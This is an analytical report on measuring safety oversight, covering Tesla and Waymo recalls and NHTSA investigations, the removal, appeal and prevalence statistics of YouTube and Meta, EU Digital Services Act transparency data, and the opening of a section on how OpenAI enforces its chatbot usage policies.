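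NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other companies' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier". Autopilot could do a lot and was easy to switch on, but its driver monitoring was weak. It also resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off when the driver corrected the car's path. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. The agency worried that Tesla's design discouraged drivers from staying involved in the driving, and that the name "Autopilot" might lead them to trust the system too much.

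The agency identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot appeared to have played a role. It closed EA22002 on 25 April 2024, more than four months after Tesla filed the recall.

### A recall without agreement

NHTSA presented its tentative conclusions to Tesla in a series of meetings starting on 16 October 2023. Tesla decided on 5 December to recall 2,031,220 cars and filed the recall (23V838) a week later. In the filing, Tesla accepted that in certain circumstances Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also wrote that it was acting to resolve the investigation, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

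The recall is therefore poor evidence of what Tesla believed about its system. Suppose Tesla would have recalled the cars with probability 0.9 if it privately accepted the regulator's findings, and 0.7 if it rejected them but wanted the investigation to end. The likelihood ratio in favour of private acceptance would then be only about 1.3. The crash analysis is much better evidence of a fault than the recall, which is more useful as a description of what changed.

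The remedy had five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) sets out:

1. Drivers could choose to switch on Autopilot with a single pull of the stalk instead of two. With this setting, a steering movement that cancelled Autosteer also cancelled cruise control, so the car slowed down and the driver was more likely to notice.
2. The car applied stricter attention checks when it approached traffic controls, such as traffic lights, away from highways.
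3. It monitored the driver more closely in the moments after Autopilot came on.
4. Drivers lost Autopilot for a week if the car had forced it off three or five times for inattention. The threshold depended on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.
5. On the Model 3 and Model Y, attention messages became larger and moved higher on the screen.

Parts 2 and 3 are monitoring, while the suspension restricts particular users. The single pull is closer to a repair because it changes how the car behaves after an accidental override. Larger messages make the existing monitoring harder to miss.

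Tesla distributed the remedy quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 1,821,966 cars, about 90% of the total, had been remedied as of the report for the first quarter of 2024, and 2,007,492, almost 99%, by the end of 2025. These figures establish only that the cars had the new software. In a recall that requires a new part, similar figures would do much to show whether owners were safer.

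### Twenty crashes with the remedy installed

On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy works. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) attributes the query to the agency's preliminary tests and to 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. The opening notice lists no injuries or deaths in these crashes, which included all three types from the earlier investigation.

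| Type of crash | Earlier investigation (467 crashes) | With the remedy installed (20 crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Struck something ahead | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Lost grip on a slippery road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Accidental override of Autosteer | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

The proportions are almost identical. If the new attention checks had mainly prevented collisions with visible hazards, those collisions would be expected to make up a smaller share afterwards. If the remedy had halved frontal collisions and left the other types unchanged, about 6 of the 20 crashes would have been frontal, and 9 or more would occur by chance only about one time in ten. This is mild evidence against a large effect on frontal collisions alone. It is not evidence against an equal reduction in all three types, which would leave the proportions unchanged.

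In track tests, NHTSA engineers compared a car without the recall remedy to one that had the remedy but whose cabin camera they had obscured. They found no difference in when the sequence of warnings began. So the recall apparently did not make the first warning come any earlier when the camera was blocked. The tests did not show how much the remedy helped when the camera had a clear view. But a driver who wants to avoid supervision can cover a camera in seconds, and some of the recalled cars were too old to have a camera the system could use.

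In cars that received the remedy as an update, the single-pull setting was off until the owner turned it on in a menu, and the driver could switch it off again. NHTSA's testers were able to change it while driving. The setting was meant for drivers who fail to notice that Autosteer has stopped, and they may be the least likely to look for it.

Tesla had also changed part of the remedy since the recall, altering the sensitivity and time window of the extra monitoring that follows engagement. NHTSA asked why, but did not say whether the new settings were stricter or looser. Tesla had separately released updates to reduce crashes on slippery roads and in turning lanes at high speed, and the agency asked why it had left these repairs out of the recall. With so many changes in a few months, even a clear fall in crashes would be hard to attribute to the driver monitoring.

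NHTSA does not appear to have published a closing notice for the query by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening it. The lack of a notice is not evidence for or against the remedy, because NHTSA could have closed the query if it had found the remedy adequate or pressed for another recall if it had not.

### Why the number of crashes is not enough

From August 2022 to the end of August 2023, NHTSA assigned 216 reported crashes to the three types, or about 17 a month. The 20 crashes with the remedy installed occurred over roughly four and a half months, or fewer than 5 a month. Taken at face value, these counts suggest that the remedy cut the monthly rate by about three quarters.

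The comparison is unsound, though. NHTSA took the later figure from a preliminary analysis while cars were still receiving the update, and counted only cars that already had it. Late reports would have raised the total. The periods also covered different seasons, which matters because almost a third of the crashes involve slippery roads.

Above all, neither count comes with the number of miles driven on Autopilot. Suppose drivers have 200 crashes in 1,000 million miles on the system one year and 150 crashes in 500 million miles the next. The count has fallen by a quarter, but the rate has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 per million miles. Tighter monitoring could easily change the mileage, because drivers who find the reminders annoying may use the system less, and suspended drivers can't use it at all. The number of Autopilot crashes would then fall even if every remaining mile was as dangerous as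 before. Whether the roads became safer would depend on how those people drove without Autopilot.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing figures on miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy. It also asked for details of each crash, including the software version, the number of warnings on that trip and the time between the last warning and the impact. An analyst could use this data to compare crash rates and see whether drivers had ignored warnings or never received any. However, NHTSA allowed Tesla to request confidential treatment for business information and to submit a public version with it blacked out.

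Tesla doesn't know about every crash. According to NHTSA, the company largely receives automatic data only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only if the car still has a working antenna and a mobile connection. Airbags deploy in 18% of the crashes that police report. A rate calculated from airbag crashes may still be useful for comparing one Tesla with another, but it leaves out most ordinary collisions. Comparisons with other manufacturers can also make Tesla look worse, because most of those NHTSA questioned relied mainly on customers to report crashes and might hear of even fewer. NHTSA also examined how individual crashes had happened, and said it did not rely on a simple comparison of crash rates.

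Individual records can mislead too. *Data confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in crash that killed a mother* (Lambert, 2026) covered a Tesla that left a highway in Alabama. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) described another death, a month later, in similar terms. In both cases Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was on, but the published record had redactions. Having driver assistance on is a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the system caused the crash. In July 2026, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Associated Press) covered a Tesla that had killed a woman in her home. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator to full speed.

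### Fewer reminders in Full Self-Driving

While the query into Autopilot stayed open, Tesla relaxed the attention checks in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a separate paid package that can drive on city streets as well as highways. FSD is also a Level 2 system, but it does not require hands on the wheel, so it relies heavily on the cabin camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

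Tesla relaxed its driver monitoring early on, in version 13.2.9. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update* reported that the system had become less sensitive to brief glances away from the road. Tesla left this out of the release notes, but owners noticed it, and the Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy then confirmed it by replying that the update was "much needed". Without his reply, outsiders would have had only drivers' impressions of the change.

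In November 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders that the car was "a little strict" about keeping eyes on the road, and that Tesla would look closely at the safety statistics and then in effect allow drivers to text. A month later, when asked about texting with version 14.2.1, Musk said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*). Texting while driving was illegal in nearly every US state, and Tesla's manual for the Model Y told drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot.

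Version 14.3.3 followed in May 2026. The Miami Herald's *Tesla FSD Now Nags Less, And That Has Safety Critics Worried* reported that drivers received fewer alerts when they looked away. According to Teslarati, a news site about Tesla, Musk confirmed that this was intentional. In the site's own road test, the driver used a phone for 80 seconds without any alert.

Yet Tesla's release notes for the same version described tighter monitoring. Tesla North's *Tesla Rolls Out Smarter Driver Monitoring With FSD Update in 2026.14.6.7* (2026) reported that the update made driver monitoring more sensitive and accurate, partly through better eye tracking. Both accounts can be true, because a camera that measures gaze more precisely will raise fewer false alarms and so alert attentive drivers less often. But greater accuracy would not explain why the car did not respond to 80 seconds of phone use. That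 result suggests that Tesla also allowed more inattention than before, although one informal test is weak evidence.

In *Article 39*, a summary of the exemptions it sought from European rules, Tesla asked to withhold requests to put hands on the wheel when the system could monitor the driver visually. A camera may well be the better check, but safety then depends on how strictly the software responds to what the camera detects, and Tesla can change that with an update.

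The safety statistics Musk appealed to describe the software together with a driver whom the car keeps reminding to watch the road. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments would no longer apply if drivers were encouraged to do other things. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 100,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99% of these errors, leaving one crash per 10 million miles. If less attentive drivers catch only 90%, the same software will lead to one crash per million miles, ten times as many. The software would have to make a tenth as many errors to keep the crash rate where it was.

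As of November 2026, Tesla's written rules still required drivers to pay attention, although its cars enforced this less than before. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, pointed out that the fine print required the 93-year-old driver in a Tesla advertisement to watch the road.

### An investigation of FSD, and a recall in China

In March 2026, between these two versions, NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of FSD that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. The agency had received reports of crashes in poor visibility, when the cameras FSD relies on had trouble seeing the road. Tesla has an updated system that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. In its opening notice, NHTSA (2026) said it would examine how well that system works, which cars have it and what warnings drivers receive, as well as six recent incidents that might be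 related.

This is a separate question from how often the car tells a driver to look up, so the investigation does not assess the relaxed checks. But the two are connected, because if the cameras lose sight of the road and the software fails to notice, the driver is the only safeguard left, and a driver who has been reading messages will need time to understand what is happening. NHTSA had separately begun investigating FSD in October 2025 over traffic violations, based on more than 50 reports, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

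In China, meanwhile, Tesla added camera monitoring of the driver through a recall of 2.74 million cars in August 2026. A new mandatory Chinese standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, comes into force in January 2027. The recall came five months before that, so it may have been a response to a fault, early preparation for the standard, or both.

Tesla's changes to driver monitoring in China and the United States involved different features and software, so they don't show that Tesla thought its cars had become more dangerous in China and safer in the United States. The American recall of 2023 dealt with Autopilot, an older and simpler product than FSD, and a carmaker could sensibly watch drivers more closely in one product and less closely in the other. Outsiders need a separate oversight trajectory for each feature in each country, because a single one for "Tesla" would mix these changes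 together.

Tesla's changes to driver monitoring may depend more on who wanted them than on the state of the technology. In the American recall, Tesla added monitoring after two years of investigation and said that it disagreed. It relaxed the checks in FSD, a product it badly wanted to sell, on its own initiative. Musk's pay package, worth up to $1 trillion, included a target of 10 million active FSD subscriptions. Tesla may see attention checks mainly as a burden and add them under pressure, or it may believe its newer software needs less supervision. Crash rates per mile for each version, before and after the reminders changed, would help distinguish between these explanations.

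### When a software update repairs the fault

Two investigations of Tesla also ended after it changed how the car itself behaved. One involved Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The investigation covered nearly 2.6 million vehicles and began after reports of cars hitting obstacles such as garage doors and other parked cars. Knobloch, in *Tesla's remote control function*, reported about a hundred such incidents and no injuries. Tesla improved how the software detected obstacles, recognised blocked cameras and reacted to moving objects such as gates. Electrek counted six updates, the last in November 2025. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor.

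The other investigation was into "phantom braking", in which cars slowed suddenly on open roads for no visible reason. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within three seconds. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released two updates in February and March 2022 to address the programming behind the problem. Reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The agency found no collisions and closed the case on 29 June 2026.

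This decline is better evidence than the count of Autopilot crashes because the investigation followed a fixed group of cars, so new sales could not add to the mileage. Owners are also unlikely to have stopped using cruise control almost entirely. Still, complaints are an imperfect measure. They had risen around the time of a recall, news coverage and the opening of the investigation, so some of the later fall may reflect fading publicity or owners who had given up complaining. An outsider with access only to the agency's complaints would also have seen fewer than 5% of the affected cars, because NHTSA had complaints about 1,182 vehicles while Tesla's own records contained incidents in 25,731.

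In both cases, NHTSA stated that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect existed. Its decisions relied heavily on the low severity of the incidents, so they do not show that the repairs worked.

### Waymo's school buses and closed freeways

Waymo runs taxis with no human driver, so it can't respond to a fault by making a driver pay more attention. In the autumn of 2025 its cars began passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove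 on.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. The company installed a fix in all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed the report on 10 December. Dating the change by the recall would therefore place it about a month late. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions linked to the fault.

Violations continued after the repair, even though the cause was known, the change was specific and installation was complete within two weeks. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, including five after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents had happened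 after the month in which Waymo said it had finished the update.

The fix may have failed, or it may have corrected the fault Waymo described while other faults produced the same behaviour. To tell which, engineers would need to know how the car's software reached its decisions in each incident. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reported Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone catches it, and schools were closed for part of that time. The rate of violations per encounter with a stopped school bus would be much more informative.

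Waymo has also used tightening as a stopgap. After its cars had trouble with construction zones on freeways, the company restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the causes, according to its recall report (Waymo, 2026). It decided on a software recall on 8 June 2026. Like Anthropic with its paused tests, Waymo stated the condition for lifting the restriction.

In November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that robotaxis had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. If the freeway incidents came after the June update, that repair was incomplete or missed a related fault. The fleet had also grown, which by itself would lead to more incidents. The school-bus recall a year earlier covered about 3,100 cars, though only those with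 one generation of the software.

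## Content moderation: why removal counts are hard to read

Social media platforms regularly publish how many posts or videos they have removed. These counts are hard for outsiders to interpret, as Tesla's crash counts were without the miles driven. A higher count may mean that a platform has become stricter, that its software has improved, that it is making more mistakes, or that its users are behaving worse. Some platforms also publish figures that help to distinguish these explanations.

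### Classifiers, reviewers and appeals

Large platforms receive too many posts for people to check them all, so classifiers do most of the first checking. A classifier scores each post for how likely it is to break a rule, and the platform decides what happens at each score. For example, the software might remove any post that scores above 95% and send those between 60% and 95% to a human reviewer. YouTube's reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter, and their decisions help train the classifiers, according to the company's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). Uploaders have 30 days to appeal against a removal. A senior reviewer who did not make the original decision then examines the video, according to the appeals page of Google's *Transparency Report*.

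A platform can tighten oversight by broadening a rule, by lowering the score at which its software removes a post, or by having people review more of the software's decisions. The first two changes restrict what users may post. Human review is a check on the software, and it often lets users post more, because reviewers reject some of the removals the software would have made. Removal counts can therefore fall when a platform tightens oversight of its software and rise when it relaxes that oversight.

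### How 5,000 removals become 8,000

If a platform makes no mistaken removals, the count is the product of three numbers:

removals = posts × violating share × share detected

Suppose users publish 1 million posts, 1% of them break the rules, and the platform detects half of those. It removes 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5,000 posts. The table shows three changes that would each raise the count to 8,000. The calculation for the broader rule assumes that the platform still detects half of each kind of violation.

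| What changed | Violating posts | Removed | Left up | Left up, judged by the old rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Detection improves to 80% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A broader rule makes 1.6% of posts violations | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |
| Users behave worse, and 1.6% of posts break the old rule | 16,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Users see fewer than half as many bad posts as before if detection has improved, but 60% more if behaviour has worsened. All three explanations predict exactly 8,000 removals, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and an outsider can't tell from the count which is more likely to be right.

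Growth has the same effect, since 1.6 million posts at the original rates would also lead to 8,000 removals. If the platform lowers its threshold and mistakenly removes 3,000 harmless posts along with the original 5,000, the published total is again 8,000, although its users are no safer.

### Sampling what people still see

Prevalence is the share of content that breaks the rules, or the share of views that go to such content. To estimate it, a platform draws a random sample of what people see and has reviewers judge every item. Because the sample doesn't depend on what classifiers flagged or users reported, it includes violations that both missed. YouTube publishes an estimate of this kind, called the violative view rate. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* described it as the company's primary measure of its responsibility work.

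In the example, prevalence among the posts left up starts at 0.50%. It falls to 0.20% if detection improves and rises to 0.81% if users behave worse. It also rises to 0.81% under the broader rule, because more posts count as violations, but reviewers who judged the same sample by the old rule would still find 0.50%. Sampling can therefore separate all three explanations only if the platform keeps the rule fixed for the comparison.

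Platforms usually measure prevalence against their current rules. Google's log of reporting changes, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, records that YouTube strengthened its policy on online gambling in early 2025, which slightly raised the violative view rate. Someone comparing the rates before and after could have mistaken the stricter policy for a decline in safety.

The sample also has to be large, because violations are rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives the example of a platform where 2% of posts break the rules. A sample of 10 posts would probably contain no violations or one, giving an estimated prevalence of 0% or 10%. YouTube's rate is far lower, under 0.2% of views. If the true rate were 0.17%, a simple random sample of 10,000 views could easily produce an estimate anywhere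 from 0.09% to 0.25% by chance. *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, 2020) deals with rates of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, at which reviewers may go many days without finding a violation. The system it describes reports an upper bound on prevalence instead of a single best estimate.

Platforms can reduce the cost of measuring prevalence by sampling suspicious items more often and giving each of them less weight in the calculation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) combines this sampling with a language model that labels the items. Labelling errors then distort the estimate. If the model wrongly marks 1 in 1,000 views of permitted content as violations, a true prevalence of 0.1% will appear as about 0.2%. Human reviewers make such errors too, so a change in their training can change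 the published figure even when what users see stays the same.

### YouTube in 2020

When YouTube began sending reviewers home in March 2020 because of the pandemic, it let its software remove more videos without human review, knowing that some of them would not have broken its rules. Limiting removals to what the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more harmful videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube deliberately accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

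YouTube relaxed its oversight of the software while becoming stricter with users. The counts below come from Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period*, Tubefilter (2020), Neowin (2020) and, for appeals in 2020, the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline. The shares of successful appeals in 2020 are YouTube's own, and the prevalence figures come from the views page of Google's *Transparency Report*.

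| Quarter | Videos removed | Appeals | Videos reinstated | Share of appeals that succeeded | Violating share of views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2019 | 5,887,021 | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% | 0.16–0.18% |
| January–March 2020 | 6.1 million | 165,941 | about 41,000 | 25% | 0.17–0.20% |
| April–June 2020 | 11,401,696 | 325,439 | about 163,000 | 50% | 0.18–0.21% |

The appeal figures for late 2019 are those first published, and Google later corrected its data for that quarter. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, removals rose by a factor of 1.9, while successful appeals roughly quadrupled. A much larger share of appeals succeeded, which better detection alone would not explain but removing more videos that broke no rules would.

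Successful appeals also set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals. As *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) explains, a platform that reverses a removal on the original evidence and under the same rule has conceded that the removal was wrong. There must therefore be at least as many wrongful removals as reversals of this kind, regardless of who chose to appeal. For YouTube's second quarter, the minimum is about 163,000 of 11.4 million removals, or 1.4%. This is approximate because some reinstatements relate to removals from the previous quarter.

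The true error rate was probably much higher. Fewer than 3% of removals led to an appeal, and many uploaders had little reason to appeal. YouTube had mostly stopped issuing strikes, which are penalties against a channel, for removals that no human had reviewed. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views. But we can't assume that half of the other removals were also mistakes, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

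Prevalence, or how likely viewers were to see a violating video, hardly changed from the first quarter to the second, even though YouTube removed nearly twice as many videos in the second. One reason may be that two thirds of the removed videos had 10 views or fewer, so taking them down had little effect on what people watched. The additional removals may also have offset an increase in harmful uploads. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

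In September 2020, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. The newspaper's report, excerpted by Nieman Lab (2020), described the machines as "overzealous censors". Bringing reviewers back tightened oversight of the software, but outsiders could learn little from it about hidden faults, because YouTube had already warned that accuracy would suffer and reviewers were also becoming available again. Prevalence was 0.15–0.17% in the third quarter and 0.16–0.18% in the fourth, so there is no sign that viewers saw more harmful videos once people took back some of the decisions.

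Comparisons across longer periods need more care. YouTube removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the year-on-year increase was only 27%. In a later quarter, Google reported 9,456,987 removals, 482,453 appeals and 72,301 reinstatements. Appeals were about 50% higher than in the spring of 2020, but only 15% of them succeeded. Someone who looked only at the number of appeals would have thought the software had become less accurate.

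### Meta's relaxing of January 2025

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, moved in the other direction in January 2025. It kept actively searching for illegal and high-severity content, but for lesser violations it began to rely more on user reports before acting. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024 the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes.

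Meta switched off the automated systems that made the most errors while it worked on them, and raised the score others needed to remove content. In some cases it also required several layers of review before a removal. These reviews added oversight of the software, although the change as a whole relaxed the limits on users.

Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. By the second quarter they had fallen by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A platform can reduce its mistakes more easily when it removes less. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that Meta had halved the amount of harmful content its algorithms removed. Suppose a platform goes from 100 removals with 15 mistakes to 50 removals with 75% fewer mistakes,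 or just under 4. The share of removals that are wrong falls only from 15% to 7.5%, and correct removals fall from 85 to about 46.

The later figures are more useful because they are rates. Meta first published its global precision, the share of removals that were correct, in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the end of June 2026 it was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so almost one removal in ten on each platform was still a mistake.

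Violent and graphic content became more common on Facebook over the same period. The figure for late 2025 comes from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (March 2026).

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January–March 2025 | about 0.09% | more sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
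| April–June 2025 | higher | the effort to reduce mistakes |
| July–September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | largely new training and workflows for the reviewers who label samples |
| October–December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | adjustments to automated detection |
| April–June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | "real world events" |

Measured prevalence roughly tripled in a year and a half. Looser moderation may not explain all of the increase, because the reviewers who labelled the samples changed how they worked in the middle of the series. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) describes a similar effect, in which better training raised the measured prevalence of violent content. Meta could settle the matter by having its retrained reviewers label a sample from late 2024. If they found a prevalence of 0.15% instead of the original 0.07%, most of the apparent increase would come from the change in labelling,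 but if they found 0.07% again, the increase would be real.

Meta's explanation for the second quarter of 2025 is fairly credible because it reflects badly on Meta's decision. The explanation "real world events" is more convenient for the company and harder to check. Prevalence on Instagram rose by the same 0.05 percentage points, to 0.14–0.15%, which would fit either an outside cause such as a war or a change in measurement that affected both platforms. Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, so the latest figures may not be comparable with earlier ones.

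The evidence on bullying is weaker. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. It rose again in the third quarter, which Meta attributed to the new labelling. Meta did not list bullying among the notable changes in either of its 2026 reports. Overall, relaxing moderation seems to have reduced mistakes and let through some additional violent content, but its effect on bullying is too small to distinguish from noise.

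An outside count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, suggested a much larger effect. The group compared abuse of US lawmakers in comments before and after the change. Ynetnews reported that comments with targeted hate rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and that comments with bullying and harassment rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", as reported in The Star's *Watchdog* (2026).

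Both could be right. Politicians attract far more abuse than most users, so abuse of them could multiply without much effect on the platform-wide average. Meta also measures prevalence by its current rules, so comments it now allows don't count. But a count of abusive comments, like a count of removals, rises whenever people comment more. A fairer test would apply the rules of December 2024 to comments on lawmakers' posts from before and after the change, and compare the share that broke them.

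### What EU law makes platforms publish

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires more than these voluntary reports. Whenever a platform restricts content, it must give the user a statement of reasons and send that statement without undue delay to a public database run by the European Commission. The database opened in September 2023, according to *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023). It records the grounds for each decision and whether the platform used automation, but not the post itself.

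Platforms must also publish summary reports at least once a year, or twice a year if they are very large (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU). The first reports in a common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). The reports must include the accuracy, precision and recall of automated moderation, and the method behind the figures. Recall is the share of violating content that the system catches, which is the "share detected" in the formula for removals.

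In principle, an outsider can check the reports against the database, since both describe the same decisions. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) does this for eight platforms, using 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. It compares the two counts of actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its terms of service. Facebook's counts were close, at 172 million in its report and 184 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million such actions on users' content, but the database contained only 170,000. Snapchat reported 19.8 million, and the database contained 690,000.

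X reported 20.9 million of these actions but filed none in the database, where it includes only decisions about illegal content. It typically submitted statements a month after the decision. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no statements as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues could not establish what caused these discrepancies, though the causes may include errors and different ways of counting. Until platforms explain them, a sudden rise in the number of statements may only reflect a change in how a platform files them.

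The reported error rates are also hard to use. Facebook put the accuracy of its automated moderation at 100%, its precision at 96% and its recall at 52%. These figures are compatible because accuracy counts every non-violating post that the system correctly leaves up. With 1 million posts and 10,000 violations, a classifier with Facebook's precision and recall would miss 4,800 violations and wrongly remove about 217 posts. Its accuracy would still be about 99.5%, compared with 99% for a classifier that removed nothing.

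YouTube reported that its software had a recall of 0.15% for users' videos and 99.96% for advertisements. Taken literally, the first figure means the software caught 15 of every 10,000 violations in users' videos. But YouTube had earlier written that automated flagging detected 94% of all violating content. That older figure is probably the share of removed videos that software flagged first, which leaves out violating videos YouTube never found. The 0.15% and 94% figures seem to measure such different things that neither is much use for judging how many harmful videos the software misses.

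Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, trace part of the problem to the law, which doesn't define accuracy. A platform may base its figure on a random sample of decisions that reviewers check again, or it may report the share of decisions that were not overturned on appeal, which it can raise by rejecting more appeals. The law also doesn't require a platform to set a target in advance. If it did, successful appeals could show that the platform had missed the target. In an example from the paper, a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of 1 million. By its own admission, at least 4.7% were wrong, so it missed the target unless more than a third of those reversals were themselves mistakes.

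User reports can set a similar limit on recall. If a platform removes 1 million posts and later confirms 140,000 violations its software had missed, recall cannot be above about 88%, even if every removal was correct. This limit holds only if the million includes every removal of that kind of content, whichever system made it.

Europe has enough appeals for such checks to matter. In the first two years of the DSA, users contested about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Users who lose can turn to independent dispute bodies. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. Few users pursue a case that far, and those who do are unusual, but the result suggests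 that platforms also reject many valid appeals.

### Combining the measures

Appeals, error rates and sampled prevalence are more informative than removal counts, but a platform can distort each of them by granting fewer appeals, choosing a flattering definition of accuracy, or changing how reviewers label the sample. Outsiders can be more confident in an explanation when measures with different weaknesses support it. YouTube's jump in successful appeals and flat prevalence in 2020 are both consistent with software removing many more innocent or little-watched videos. At Meta in 2025, mistakes fell and violent content rose, as one would expect from a higher threshold for removal.

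Whenever a platform changes a rule or retrains its reviewers, the most useful addition would be to judge the same random sample by both the old and the new standard for one quarter and publish both results. YouTube could have done this for its gambling rule, and Meta for its new labelling in 2025. Outsiders could then subtract the effect of the new standard and see how much of the change in the reported figures came from the platform's users or its software.

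## Rules for using chatbots and image generators

Social media platforms moderate what their users post. The developer of a chatbot or image generator also has to control what its own system produces, so it can tighten oversight in more places. Tightening it in one place may leave the others unchanged.

### From a written policy to a closed account

A usage policy is a published list of things people may not do with a product, but it doesn't stop them unless the company enforces it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its policy on violence in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model to refuse requests for instructions or plans that would help someone carry out an attack. Automated systems, including classifiers and blocklists, search conversations for possible violations, and trained staff read the flagged ones in context. The staff can dismiss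 a flag, ban the account or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. If OpenAI concludes there is an imminent and credible risk to other people, it tells the police. Banned users can appeal.

Many products also filter requests and answers, and check users' ages to decide which rules apply. ChatGPT uses signals such as behaviour to estimate whether a user is under 18. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, adults it wrongly places in the teenage version can prove their age through Persona, a verification company.

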